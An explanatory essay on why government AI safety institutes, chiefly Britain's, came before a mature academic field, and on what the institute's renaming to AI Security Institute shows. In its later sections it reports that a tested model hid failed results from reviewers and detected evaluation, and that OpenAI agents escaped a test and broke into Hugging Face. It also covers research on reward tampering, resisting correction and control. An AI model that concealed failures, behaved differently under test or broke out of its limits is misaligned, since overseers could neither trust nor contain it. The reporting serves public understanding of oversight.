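# Why government AI safety institutes came before a mature academic field, and what their renamings show

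## What a mature research field has, and what AI safety had in 2023

AI safety is research on preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence, whether from accidents, misuse or people losing control of a system. Between 2023 and 2025 the United Kingdom, the United States and several other governments set up institutes for it. Much of their work is evaluation, which means structured testing of what an AI model can do or tends to do, mostly of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. The timing was unusual. A government that wants a public health laboratory can hire from departments that have taught the subject for generations, but when Britain opened its institute in November 2023, few universities taught AI safety under that name, and the people who worked on it disagreed about what it included. In 2025 the British institute replaced "safety" in its name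 with "security". The American one dropped the word too, becoming a center for "standards and innovation", and changed its name again in 2026.

How far governments were ahead of universities in AI safety depends on how much academic infrastructure the field had. Academic infrastructure means the journals, conferences, degrees, posts, societies, textbooks and public grants through which a field trains people and judges their work. A field is academically mature when it has most of these and its members broadly agree on methods. Institutionalization is a wider process, in which an activity gains organizations, rules and money that outlive its founders. An activity can be partly institutionalized without a university department, for example through a government institute.

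### How disciplines form

According to *Facilitating Interdisciplinary Research* (2005), a report by the US National Academies, a new discipline usually matures once it attracts enough productive people to justify its own societies, journals and departments. Neuroscience is the report's clearest example. Until the 1960s, most people who studied the brain called themselves anatomists, physiologists, psychologists or biochemists. The International Brain Research Organization dates from 1960 and the American Society for Neuroscience from 1969, and the society's membership rose from 1,000 in 1970 to about 34,000 in 2000. Geobiology, the study of how life and the earth's surface affect each other, developed more slowly at first. A Dutch biologist used the term in 1934. After a colloquium in December 2000, the field gained a division of the Geological Society of America in 2001, a journal called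 *Geobiology* in 2003 and an international training course in 2004. A discipline can evidently acquire such institutions within three or four years if the people and the problems are already there, so the lack of a journal in any given year is weak evidence that a subject has no substance.

People take up a new subject partly for career reasons. *Social factors in the origins of a new science* (Ben-David and Collins, 1966) makes this argument about psychology. Its central figure is Wilhelm Wundt, a physiologist who moved into philosophy and in 1879 founded the first continuously operating psychological laboratory, in Leipzig. The paper calls this move "role hybridization", in which a scholar takes a position in one field while keeping the methods of another, and the mixture becomes a new occupation for which students can train. Historians have been less sure, and *Academic Politics in the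 History of Science* (1980) doubts that the explanation fits anyone except Wundt. It also reports that, by Wundt's own count, he had had seventeen assistants by 1909, only three of whom obtained permanent posts at other German-speaking universities. A laboratory can exist long before a discipline forms around it, and thirty years after Wundt's opened, the new science still had few jobs at home for the people it trained.

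*Social organization of knowledge* (Hjørland, 2007) summarizes a distinction that the sociologist Richard Whitley drew in a 1984 book. The intellectual organization of a science consists of its theories and classifications, such as the periodic table, while its social organization consists of its institutes, faculties and division of labour. The two need not match. For example, chemists do not sort themselves into departments by the periodic table, and an administrative change around 2002 moved psychology at the University of Copenhagen from the humanities to the social sciences. Whitley also asked how uncertain researchers are about what a procedure will yield and whether colleagues will accept the result. When that uncertainty is low, a field has agreed methods.

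*A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (Frickel and Gross, 2005) went further and treated new fields as relatives of social movements, organized and contentious. *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, an interview by Muehlhauser (2014), lists the theory's four propositions. A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status scholars have complaints about the main tendencies of the day. It is more likely to succeed if it has resources such as funding, jobs, prestige and access to rare equipment or data. It also needs places where members can spend time with possible recruits, and it has to present its ideas in terms that address the concerns of people already in the field. Frickel and Gross drew these propositions from case studies and offered them as a starting point, and Frickel conceded in the interview that the theory was unfinished as a practical recipe. On this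 view, good ideas alone are never enough. Linköping University's *The origins of new disciplines in biology*, which describes a project on 22 research areas over nearly two centuries, starts from the same premise, that there are always more good ideas than resources to develop them. Muehlhauser worked for an AI safety nonprofit, so at least some people in the field were studying how fields get built nine years before the first institute opened.

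Together, these accounts suggest eight milestones for a young field: a dedicated journal, an archival conference (one whose papers form a permanent record), a degree programme, named chairs, a professional society, a textbook, a line of public grants, and agreed methods. The first seven belong to what Whitley calls social organization, and only the last is intellectual. A field could easily have agreed methods but lack most of the other milestones, or the other way round.

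### The score on a narrow definition

The result depends on what counts as AI safety. In the narrow sense, AI safety deals with the dangers of advanced systems, such as models that deceive their users, escape control or help someone cause mass casualties. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* links this sense to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something close to it, and traces its separate history back to early cybernetics and a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener.

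The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, wanted to count AI safety papers. As it explains in *How we define AI safety*, it found no authoritative journal, no single category for the subject in the leading research repositories and no widely accepted standard for what counted as AI safety research, so it had to write its own definition. Staff then labelled articles by hand, revised the definition over several rounds and used their labels to build a classifier.

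Conferences matter more than journals in machine learning, and by 2023 safety research had a small presence at them. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, an analysis posted on the web forum LessWrong, covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at the three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. It used a language model to classify each paper by its title and abstract, separating safety in the narrow sense from work on reliability, fairness and general capabilities. It found nine safety papers in 2019 and 101 in 2023, or 1.5% of the 6,619 papers accepted that year. Tests for dangerous capabilities, which governments were about to hire people to do, account for only 55 of the 2,328 safety papers from 2019 to 2026, and that category grew from almost nothing. The tally leaves out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, where much of the field's work appears, so it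 is a better measure of how far safety had entered mainstream machine learning than of how much safety research existed.

For degrees, chairs, societies and textbooks, the evidence is more indirect. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* identifies four mechanisms by which the community developed its ideas and passed them on: online community-building (through career advice and web forums), forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. A similar list for a settled discipline would probably put degrees near the top. Their absence here does not prove that nobody taught the subject. Some professors certainly supervised students on it, and a study of a community's culture may omit courses and chairs. But the reliance on forums and career advice for recruitment suggests that university departments were probably not yet the field's main recruiters.

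Money had begun to arrive, though through unusual channels. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* found that 120 papers acknowledged the foundation Open Philanthropy, against ten for the next philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund. That comparison covers only a chosen list of safety funders, so it doesn't measure public grants. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) noted that Britain had just put £100 million into a "Foundation Model Taskforce", a body inside government. They also called AI safety a "young research program" and judged its prevailing technical agenda inadequate. Researchers had not settled on methods either, including how to test a model.

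### Where the researchers were

People were working on AI safety all the same. The EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources* gives a second-hand estimate of about 400 full-time staff in 2022, 650 in 2023 and 1,100 in 2025. The original basis for these figures is unclear, so they give only a rough sense of scale. By comparison, the Society for Neuroscience had 1,000 members in 1970, a year after its founding. Society members and full-time staff are different things, and many brain researchers at the time presumably belonged to no society, but AI safety in 2023 does not look absurdly small for a field that was just getting organized.

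Where the staff sat was more peculiar than how many there were. Of the 2,328 conference papers, Google DeepMind researchers have their names on 107, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51. If one counts only the organization that presumably led the work, the order changes: MATS comes first with 48 papers, then the Montreal institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. MATS is a fellowship programme. It brings in newcomers for a limited period, gives each a mentor with experience in the field and expects research at the end, and many of the mentors in this system work at company laboratories. A fellow may write a publishable safety paper without enrolling for a degree in anything called AI safety. Programmes of this kind, which rely heavily on philanthropic money, did part of the job that doctoral schools do elsewhere. (The count of lead organizations is generous to Mila, since the classifier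 credited it with some papers that its members had only co-written or mentored.)

Frickel and Gross's list of resources helps explain the pattern. The scarce equipment in this field is the frontier model, and companies own it, though that was not inevitable. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* points out that less than a decade ago a university could easily afford the handful of graphics processors needed to train a language model, and that even so, OpenAI made the breakthrough behind GPT in 2018. As models grew, ordinary academic laboratories could no longer afford to train the largest ones. Someone who wanted to study the newest systems from the inside had good reason to join a developer, and a foundation grant or a fellowship was the next best option.

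The community thus had working substitutes for most of what a discipline provides: forums instead of journals, fellowships instead of doctorates, and a foundation instead of a research council. Transformer suggests that the researchers avoided academia's drawbacks this way but may also have lost some of its strengths. One likely loss was that outsiders found the field hard to judge. A minister who wants a toxicologist can look for a doctorate and publications in journals that other toxicologists respect, but the equivalent signals in AI safety meant most to people already in the field. The community still had influence despite its isolation from universities. Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, describes members who had spread through the technology industry, academia and policy organizations, and could therefore count on being heard in debates about AI.

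### The wider field

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reject the narrow definition. They argue that equating AI safety with existential risk excludes people who work on safety for other reasons, misleads the public about the range of the work, and provokes resistance among those who doubt the predictions. To support this, they systematically reviewed the research. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work for papers that combined AI or machine learning with words beginning in "safe", "robust" or "align", and ended the search on 1 November 2023, in the month the British institute opened. The search produced 2,666 papers, and following citations from eleven influential papers added 117 more. They kept 383 after dropping papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive, or applied only to one narrow use.

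The largest of the eight groups of papers deals with noise and outliers, such as classifiers that fail when labels are wrong or images corrupted. The next largest deals with the lack of monitoring, which includes interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and privacy. The smallest covers undesirable behaviour, such as agents that tamper with their own reward signal or resist correction, and includes the few papers on existential risk. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) reports that roughly two-thirds of the papers propose or test a concrete remedy, and only a very small fraction deal explicitly with extinction. On this view, AI safety continues older engineering work. Research on safe agents draws on control theory, research on robust classifiers draws on reliability engineering, and the study of attacks draws on computer security. The Edinburgh Futures Institute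 makes the related claim that algorithmic audits and red-teaming exercises, in which testers attack a system to find its weak points, came largely from interdisciplinary teams in "Responsible AI" research over the past decade.

The field was larger when defined broadly. ETO's definition covers research on getting AI systems to do their intended job in real conditions with few harmful side effects. It includes robustness, explainability and bias as well as alignment, the effort to make systems follow human intentions. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 such articles between 2018 and 2023, with growth of 312% over the period, but they made up only about 2% of AI research. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, which used an earlier round of the data, describes clusters on data poisoning, fairness, explainability and gender bias. ETO identifies safety articles with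 a classifier, which produces some false positives. The count also misses unpublished safety research, a gap noted in Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*, and some of that work is probably done at companies.

The wide definition also changes which institutions appear to lead the field. On ETO's *AI safety* page, with figures for 2019 to 2024, Carnegie Mellon leads with 646 articles, followed by Tsinghua University in Beijing with 588, and the top six producers are all universities or academies. The ten most productive companies include Microsoft, IBM and the car-parts maker Robert Bosch, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Anyone who counted this way in 2023 would have found AI safety research in large university departments, as one would expect of a science, and would have had trouble seeing why governments needed to build anything from scratch.

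The milestones come out differently too:

| Milestone, November 2023 | Narrow definition | Wide definition |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated journal | None with authority | None of its own; papers in interdisciplinary and safety-engineering journals |
| Archival conference | Borrowed: 101 papers at three machine-learning conferences that year | Borrowed: the main computer-science conferences |
| Degree programme | No clear sign; forums, career advice and fellowships instead | Borrowed from computer science and engineering |
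| Named chairs | Scattered university researchers | Borrowed: posts in the parent disciplines |
| Professional society | No clear sign | Borrowed from the parent disciplines |
| Textbook | No clear sign | Borrowed from the parent disciplines |
| Public grants | Beginning; philanthropy prominent | Available, usually under other headings |
| Agreed methods | Disputed | Established within specialties, lacking across them |

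The key word in the right-hand column is "borrowed". A specialist in robust control had a society, a textbook and a career, but as a control engineer. Similarly, part of Gyevnar's funding came from a British public centre for doctoral training in natural language processing, a different discipline from AI safety. In Whitley's terms, much of the intellectual content was old, but the social organization that would have joined it into one field was missing. Theoretical and applied work were also poorly connected. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh report that theoretical papers tend to offer general frameworks, while applied papers test concrete algorithms that often lack the guarantees theorists can prove.

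The review's databases leave out most preprints and forum posts, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge, and these are central outlets for people who worry about extinction. The rarity of that subject among the 383 papers therefore reflects where people publish as well as what they care about. The wide field was also younger than the older fields it drew on. Control theory has a long history, but the reviewed literature on AI safety grows noticeably only from 2016. And skill in handling noisy labels is not enough to find out whether a frontier model would help a novice make a biological weapon. The narrow score matters more for the institutes because it covers the work they set out to do. The wide score shows how many specialists in neighbouring fields they could have called on.

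Neither definition has won. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, find no consensus on what makes a topic part of AI safety. They argue that the question matters because a discipline's boundaries affect how people teach, confer and do research. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, show that the meaning of "safety" is expanding to include less severe harms, including harms to mental wellbeing. They describe benefits and drawbacks of this expansion without judging which are greater. The dispute fits Frickel and Gross's argument that a movement has to describe itself in terms that potential allies accept. Inviting "everyone" is a way to seek allies among engineers who have read nothing about superintelligence.

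### Where the field stands in 2026

AI safety has progressed most on the conference milestone. Safety papers in the narrow sense rose from 101 in 2023 to 370 in 2024 and 744 in 2025. In 2026 they reached 999, or 8.3% of accepted papers, with NeurIPS not yet counted. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a verified tie to one of the safety organizations or funders that *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* tracks. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with retrievable text did. The tracked organizations publish more every year, but most of the growth now comes from researchers outside them, as one would expect when a movement enters its parent discipline.

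The wide field has kept growing too. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports figures through 2024. The American share of 21%, or 11,829 articles, implies a total of roughly 56,000 over six years. Chinese output rose by 365% between 2019 and 2024, and American output by 66%. There are no comparable yearly figures for chairs, degrees and societies, so their progress since 2023 is harder to measure. Some of the topics most specific to the narrow field have hardly reached the conferences. Of the 2,328 safety papers since 2019, nine are on control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is working against its operators, and five are on model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the fault.

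## How the United Kingdom built a research unit inside a ministry

When the British government decided to test frontier models, the responsible ministry employed one person with research experience of them. Nitarshan Rajkumar had put a PhD on hold in April 2023 to join the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had about 1,500 civil servants. By October 2026 the unit that Rajkumar helped to recruit had over a hundred technical experts. It had changed its name three times and still had no statutory basis, meaning that no act of Parliament had created it or defined its duties, so a minister could undo it alone.

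### From taskforce to institute

The unit began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 with £100 million, as Computer Weekly reported. (A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model that developers adapt to many uses.) Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair in June and answered jointly to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the science secretary, Michelle Donelan. Hogarth called the taskforce a start-up inside government, but its first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023) explained that it was an ordinary part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The ministry's top official accounted for its spending, ministers answered for it in Parliament, and the Treasury applied its usual controls. Ministers could therefore create the taskforce without legislation. The same arrangement later let a minister rename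 it and change its remit by announcement.

On 7 September 2023, the day of that first report, it became the Frontier AI Taskforce. Hogarth justified the new name by pointing to the risks of frontier AI. A system that approached human skill at writing software could worsen cyberattacks, and one that got better at modelling biology could worsen biological threats. Hogarth wanted a neutral third party to design the tests for these abilities so that AI companies would not be assessing their own systems.

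The first advisory board suggests whom the government regarded as experts on the subject. Two of its seven members were AI researchers: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Paul Christiano, who had run the language-model alignment team at OpenAI. Three came from national security, including the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The other two were a leading family doctor and the entrepreneur Matt Clifford, who served as vice-chair.

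The taskforce's deadline was the first global summit on AI safety, which Sunak had offered to host at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Hogarth's researchers were to open the summit with ten-minute demonstrations of misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. The UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* records that on 26 October Sunak gave a speech on AI and the government published a paper on frontier risks that drew partly on intelligence assessments. Sunak also announced that an AI Safety Institute would continue the work of the taskforce, then about four months old, on a longer-term basis.

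Hogarth (2024) reported in *AI Safety Institute* that the summit's participants, including the United States, China and the European Union, signed a declaration that AI "poses significant risks", and that nine leading companies agreed to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release. The summit also commissioned an international report on the science of AI safety, with Bengio as chair and the new institute as secretariat. On the summit's second day, Donelan (2023) told the chair of a House of Lords committee in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* that the taskforce was moving into "a more permanent structure".

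The institute had three functions: to evaluate advanced models, to carry out foundational safety research and to help others exchange information. The trade association techUK listed them in its *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute*. The institute's stated mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It had no power to order a test or block a release, but a laboratory can pursue that mission without those powers.

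### What took the place of a discipline

AI safety had few degrees or journals by which to judge expertise, so Hogarth's team used a cruder measure, its researchers' combined years of experience in frontier AI. The total was three years when Hogarth arrived and 50 eleven weeks later, in September 2023. That month Hogarth said that the team would grow by another order of magnitude, without naming a date. The total rose to 150 over the next seven weeks, according to the second report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023). It then grew slowly, to 168 in January 2024, a little more than three times the September figure.

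The measure counted time served, so a mediocre researcher added as much as a brilliant one. It also favoured people who had worked for companies, because companies owned the frontier models. By February 2024 the institute had 23 technical researchers. If the 168 years belonged to them alone, they averaged about seven years each. Hardly anyone had published on AI safety at the main conferences seven years earlier, so much of this experience was presumably in machine learning more generally. Still, ministers could follow the figure from one report to the next.

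The first recruits had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft and three safety organizations: Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's work on the governance of advanced AI, joined in October 2023. Geoffrey Irving, who had led Google DeepMind's Scalable Alignment Team, followed in early 2024. According to Hogarth, a potential recruit had warned the previous July that the taskforce might get some good people but perhaps never someone like Irving. In a field with few chairs or prizes, hiring one well-known researcher shows others that a place is worth joining. AI researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area also helped by urging people they knew to apply, and Hogarth thanked them after a trip there.

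Hogarth said the hardest part of building the taskforce was persuading leading researchers to join the government, because pay in machine learning had risen sharply and the big laboratories also offered prestige and a chance to learn. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," the Frontier AI Taskforce reported. It offered researchers a place on the first team in any G7 government able to evaluate frontier models, and some evidently accepted less money to join.

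Universities contributed several senior people, mostly on terms that let them keep their academic careers. Yarin Gal became a research director while remaining an associate professor of machine learning at Oxford. David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge, helped to set up the research programme and returned to academia and advocacy after six months. Chris Summerfield, an Oxford professor of cognitive neuroscience, arrived in February 2024 to lead work on societal impacts. At that point, two of the institute's three research directors were Oxford academics. The government could find no AI safety department to hire from, so it hired individuals from the neighbouring disciplines that the wide definition of AI safety includes.

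The taskforce turned to outside organizations for specialized tests. By the end of October 2023 it had eleven partners, none of them a university. ARC Evals, a non-profit, had already tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic for their ability to copy themselves and adapt without human help. Trail of Bits, a security firm, worked on cyber risks, and Apollo Research studied deception and loss of control. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific was also a partner, and the Collective Intelligence Project lent its two founders to develop tests of social effects. By February 2024 the network had more than twenty members. These partners let a small team cover subjects in which it had few specialists. But they came largely from the same community as the team's recruits, so the government's tests could easily have missed whatever that community overlooked.

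These people could do little without access to the models. The institute relied on voluntary access, meaning that developers let it test their models without being legally required to. Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had promised deep access in June 2023, but at the end of October the taskforce was still working with companies to secure it. At Bletchley the companies made their wider commitment to testing before release, and by February 2024 the institute had started such tests.

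The institute tested models in four areas. For misuse, researchers asked how far a model lowers the barriers for someone planning a chemical, biological or cyber attack. For societal impacts, they studied what people use AI systems for and how that use affects them. For autonomous systems, they examined whether a model could copy itself, deceive people or build more powerful models. For safeguards, they tested how well a developer's protections hold up against attempts to get round them. By December 2025 the institute had evaluated more than 30 models. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) notes that these included some open-source models, which anyone can test without permission. For the rest, the institute could examine before release only what a company chose to show it.

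The researchers also needed computing power. The taskforce worked with a data science team in Downing Street to meet its immediate needs. It also supported DSIT and the University of Bristol in setting up Isambard-AI, a supercomputer with thousands of graphics processors, open to other public-sector researchers. The government was therefore building academic infrastructure alongside its own unit. The institute later made grants to outside researchers.

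The AI Security Institute's best-known tool is Inspect, a software platform for running safety evaluations, which it released as open source shortly before the Seoul summit of May 2024. Its *Fourth progress report* lists Inspect beside the institute's first technical blog post on model evaluations, a new office in San Francisco and Leung's appointment as chief technology officer. A common platform can partly substitute for agreed methods. If two teams run the same test in the same software, they can at least tell whether a difference in their results comes from the model or from how the test was set up. But sharing a platform does not show whether the test measures anything that matters, such as real help to someone who wants to build a weapon.

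The institute had no close substitute for a journal. Hogarth modelled its progress reports on the updates that start-ups send to investors, and they are full of hires and partnerships. The AI Security Institute later acknowledged that for its first two years it had shared test results mainly within government and with AI companies. Some secrecy makes sense, since a detailed account of how a model helps with a biological weapon could itself help someone build one. But it left outside researchers with limited means of checking the institute's work, and a discipline depends heavily on such checks. Bengio's international report, which covered published research from across the field, filled part of the gap. Thirty countries, the European Union and the United Nations took part in the first meeting of its advisory panel.

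### The new name and the argument over it

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, science and technology secretary in the Labour government elected in 2024, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. An AI summit in Paris had ended a few days earlier. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, tied the new name to risks with security implications: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

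Kyle also announced a new criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home office, the interior ministry, on subjects including the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also assess the risks of frontier models with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the research organization of the Ministry of Defence. According to the release, the institute's other security partners included the National Cyber Security Centre, and it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle nevertheless said that the institute's work "won't change".

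Ten days later Kyle (2025) gave reasons for the new name in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee. Kyle wrote that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly increased over the previous 18 months, and that the name matched what the public expected of such a body. Bias would be handled by other DSIT programmes, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways to reduce discrimination by AI systems. Kyle had also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed. The institute's remit still included one of the oldest concerns of AI safety. Citing Bengio's report, Kyle wrote that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them, and that the government could not ignore this.

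In a written statement to Parliament on the same day, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) went further and said that the name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". Hogarth made a similar claim in the press release. The taskforce's early history largely supports them. Three of its first seven advisers came from national security, and its first report opened with cyber and biological threats, which were also the first subjects of the institute's misuse testing. But the early work also covered societal harm, which was the subject of one of the four Bletchley demonstrations and one of the four testing areas in 2024. The taskforce had also recruited Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in the social harms of AI, in October 2023.

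Chowdhury had stopped being a research director by February 2024, a year before the renaming, and the institute said it would find other ways to collaborate. Its plan for societal impacts at that time covered the effects of AI on users and the tasks they gave it, and did not name bias or free speech. So when Kyle said the institute would not work on these subjects, he was mostly ruling out work it might have taken up later. That could still matter, because any other part of DSIT that studied bias would presumably lack the access to unreleased models that companies had granted the institute.

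The AI Now Institute, a research organization that often criticizes the technology industry, objected on different grounds. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, had led the Trail of Bits partnership with the taskforce in 2023 and, before that, the safety evaluation of Codex, a programming model, at OpenAI. Khlaaf saw the agreement with the defence laboratory as a sign that Britain was moving toward using frontier models in defence and national security. She argued that such models have cyber vulnerabilities of their own and that an adversary may be able to extract sensitive data from them. She welcomed the prospect that the institute might investigate these risks, but feared that piecemeal or superficial tests, done in the name of security, would make the systems appear safe before they were ready. She wanted independent evaluation, insulated from partnerships with industry.

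Khlaaf and Kyle were largely talking about different dangers. Kyle's examples concern criminals and hostile states using AI against Britain, while Khlaaf's concern the British state's own reliance on systems it cannot fully secure. More tests of whether a model helps attackers would not address her concern, because a model could pass them all and still leak military data. The press release announcing the new name gave some support to her point about industry. It also announced an agreement for Anthropic to help the government use AI in public services, and quoted the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, praising the plan. A different unit, Sovereign AI, had made the agreement, but the government was still becoming a partner of a company whose models its own institute tested.

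The institute's later output supports Kyle's claim of continuity better than the announcement would suggest. In December 2025 it published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public analysis of trends, based on evaluations dating back to November 2023. The results come from before and after the renaming and cover chemistry, biology and cybersecurity, among other subjects. The institute described its interests as national security, public safety and the economy, which is broader than crime and defence. The report also reduced the secrecy of the first two years, although the institute published only a selection of aggregated results. Outsiders could follow the trends in capabilities but could not easily judge whether any one model had been scrutinised as thoroughly as Khlaaf wanted.

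The institute also continued its work on loss of control, which in 2023 had seemed to belong more to "safety" than to "security". By late 2026, the institute had more influence with the prime minister on this subject than on any other.

### Money, staff and a letter to the prime minister

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, the second since Sunak. The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, now attended cabinet, and his post was split between the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. In late November the institute's website still described it as part of DSIT.

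In September the institute lost its most prominent full-time leader, Jade Leung, who had been there since October 2023 and had helped to build the technical programme. Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that, for personal reasons, she was stepping back from two full-time jobs, as the institute's chief technology officer and as the prime minister's adviser on AI. She would become vice-chair and take up a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution. She would also be security adviser to the AI Taskforce, a government body with a name similar to the institute's original one.

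On 24 October HM Treasury promised the institute an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, which is more than the taskforce started with (*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The same package set aside £165 million for biosecurity, including a new AI Biosecurity Lab to which OpenAI and Anthropic would contribute up to £200 million in credits for using their models. Another £70 million went to a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. By this time the institute was one of several British bodies concerned with AI and security.

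| Date | Research staff | Money announced |
|---|---|---|
| April to June 2023 | 1 frontier AI researcher in the ministry, with 3 years' experience | £100 million for the taskforce |
| September 2023 | 50 years' combined experience | |
| October 2023 | 150 years' combined experience | |
| January to February 2024 | 23 technical researchers; 168 years' combined experience | |
| May 2024 | More than 30 technical researchers | |
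| October 2026 | More than 100 technical experts | An additional £120 million for the institute |

The staffing figures do not form a consistent series, because the taskforce reported years of experience in 2023 and the later counts of "researchers" and "experts" may not cover the same jobs. The target for the end of 2024 was 50 to 60 technical researchers. If the definitions are similar enough, the technical staff roughly tripled between May 2024 and October 2026. Ministers announced the sums of money as totals for particular purposes, so dividing them by the number of years would not give an annual budget. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) reports £500 million of new money in the autumn Budget for frontier testing, cyber defences and the protection of public services, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. If the £500 million includes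 the institute's £120 million, the institute's share is about a quarter.

On 29 November the institute's two directors warned the government in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They wrote that it was highly uncertain how far the process would go, and whether AI could eventually build more capable AI with no human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. They believed, again with great uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The next day Burnham read from the letter to the Liaison Committee, where the chairs of parliamentary committees question the prime minister. He added that the prospect of recursive self-improvement had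 come a lot closer in recent months. Some news reports credited that remark to the letter, but the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) shows that it was his own.

The institute's measurements supported at least part of the warning. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports its finding on the length of cyber tasks that models can complete without help. That length had been doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold a year. By February 2026, with newer models, it was doubling in under five months, or growing more than fivefold a year, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still. The trend is weaker evidence about control than about hacking skills, because a model can become a better hacker without becoming harder to supervise.

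On control, the directors relied more on the limits of present methods. They told Burnham that current safety techniques have significant limitations and that nobody has reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the letter also described a test of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in which the model hid failed results from reviewers and, in 85% of runs, suspected that someone was examining it. A model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere, which is a problem for any institute whose main product is tests. The letter also shows that the institute was still working on deception and loss of control 21 months after "safety" was removed from its name.

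Burnham answered with four principles for an international agreement: human control, openness about risks, independent verification and the use of AI for good. He said Britain would seek that agreement during its G20 presidency in 2027, and that the institute would publish details of proposed standards before the group's meeting in Miami in December. He also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and credited Sunak with founding the institute, which he called "a global asset". Few research units so young can have had this much attention from a prime minister, and being inside government helped. The institute's directors could write to him on a Sunday and hear their words in Parliament the next day. But Burnham also asked for the letter to be published, which a less sympathetic prime minister might not have done.

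### Expertise without legal powers

By then several people had asked whether an expert unit was enough. In July 2026 OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Onwurah wrote to Narayan about the incident in September (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked whether the government still thought AI companies' voluntary commitments were sufficient or was considering statutory requirements, and whether the rules for reporting such incidents were adequate. In October Taylor asked in the political magazine The House whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew, but credited it with keeping Britain in touch with American and Chinese work on increasingly powerful agents (*The UK's AI Security Institute*, 2026).

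Onwurah's letter raised a second problem, similar to Khlaaf's worry about industry. Matt Clifford, vice-chair of the taskforce's first advisory board and later an AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest. She was complaining about ARIA, and did not suggest that the institute had been lenient with anyone. But Britain had staffed its effort from a small community in which companies, foundations and government draw on the same people, so movement between them was part of the arrangement from the start. A university department with permanent posts would let some researchers work outside that community, though many academics also work with companies.

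In a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) defended the emphasis on expertise by comparing the institute to the factory inspectorate of 1833. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in mills, but they achieved little because the state lacked the means to enforce them, so the government appointed four inspectors. Narayan concluded that protection takes institutions with deep expertise as well as laws, and promised to legislate wherever necessary and also look beyond legislation.

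The comparison supports the case that expertise matters, since a law on frontier models would be of little use if nobody in government could test them. The institute already has the specialists that the government of 1833 had to find, but it lacks the factory inspectors' legal right of access. The Factory Act let inspectors enter mills without the owner's consent, while an AI company can still decide which models the institute's specialists see and when.

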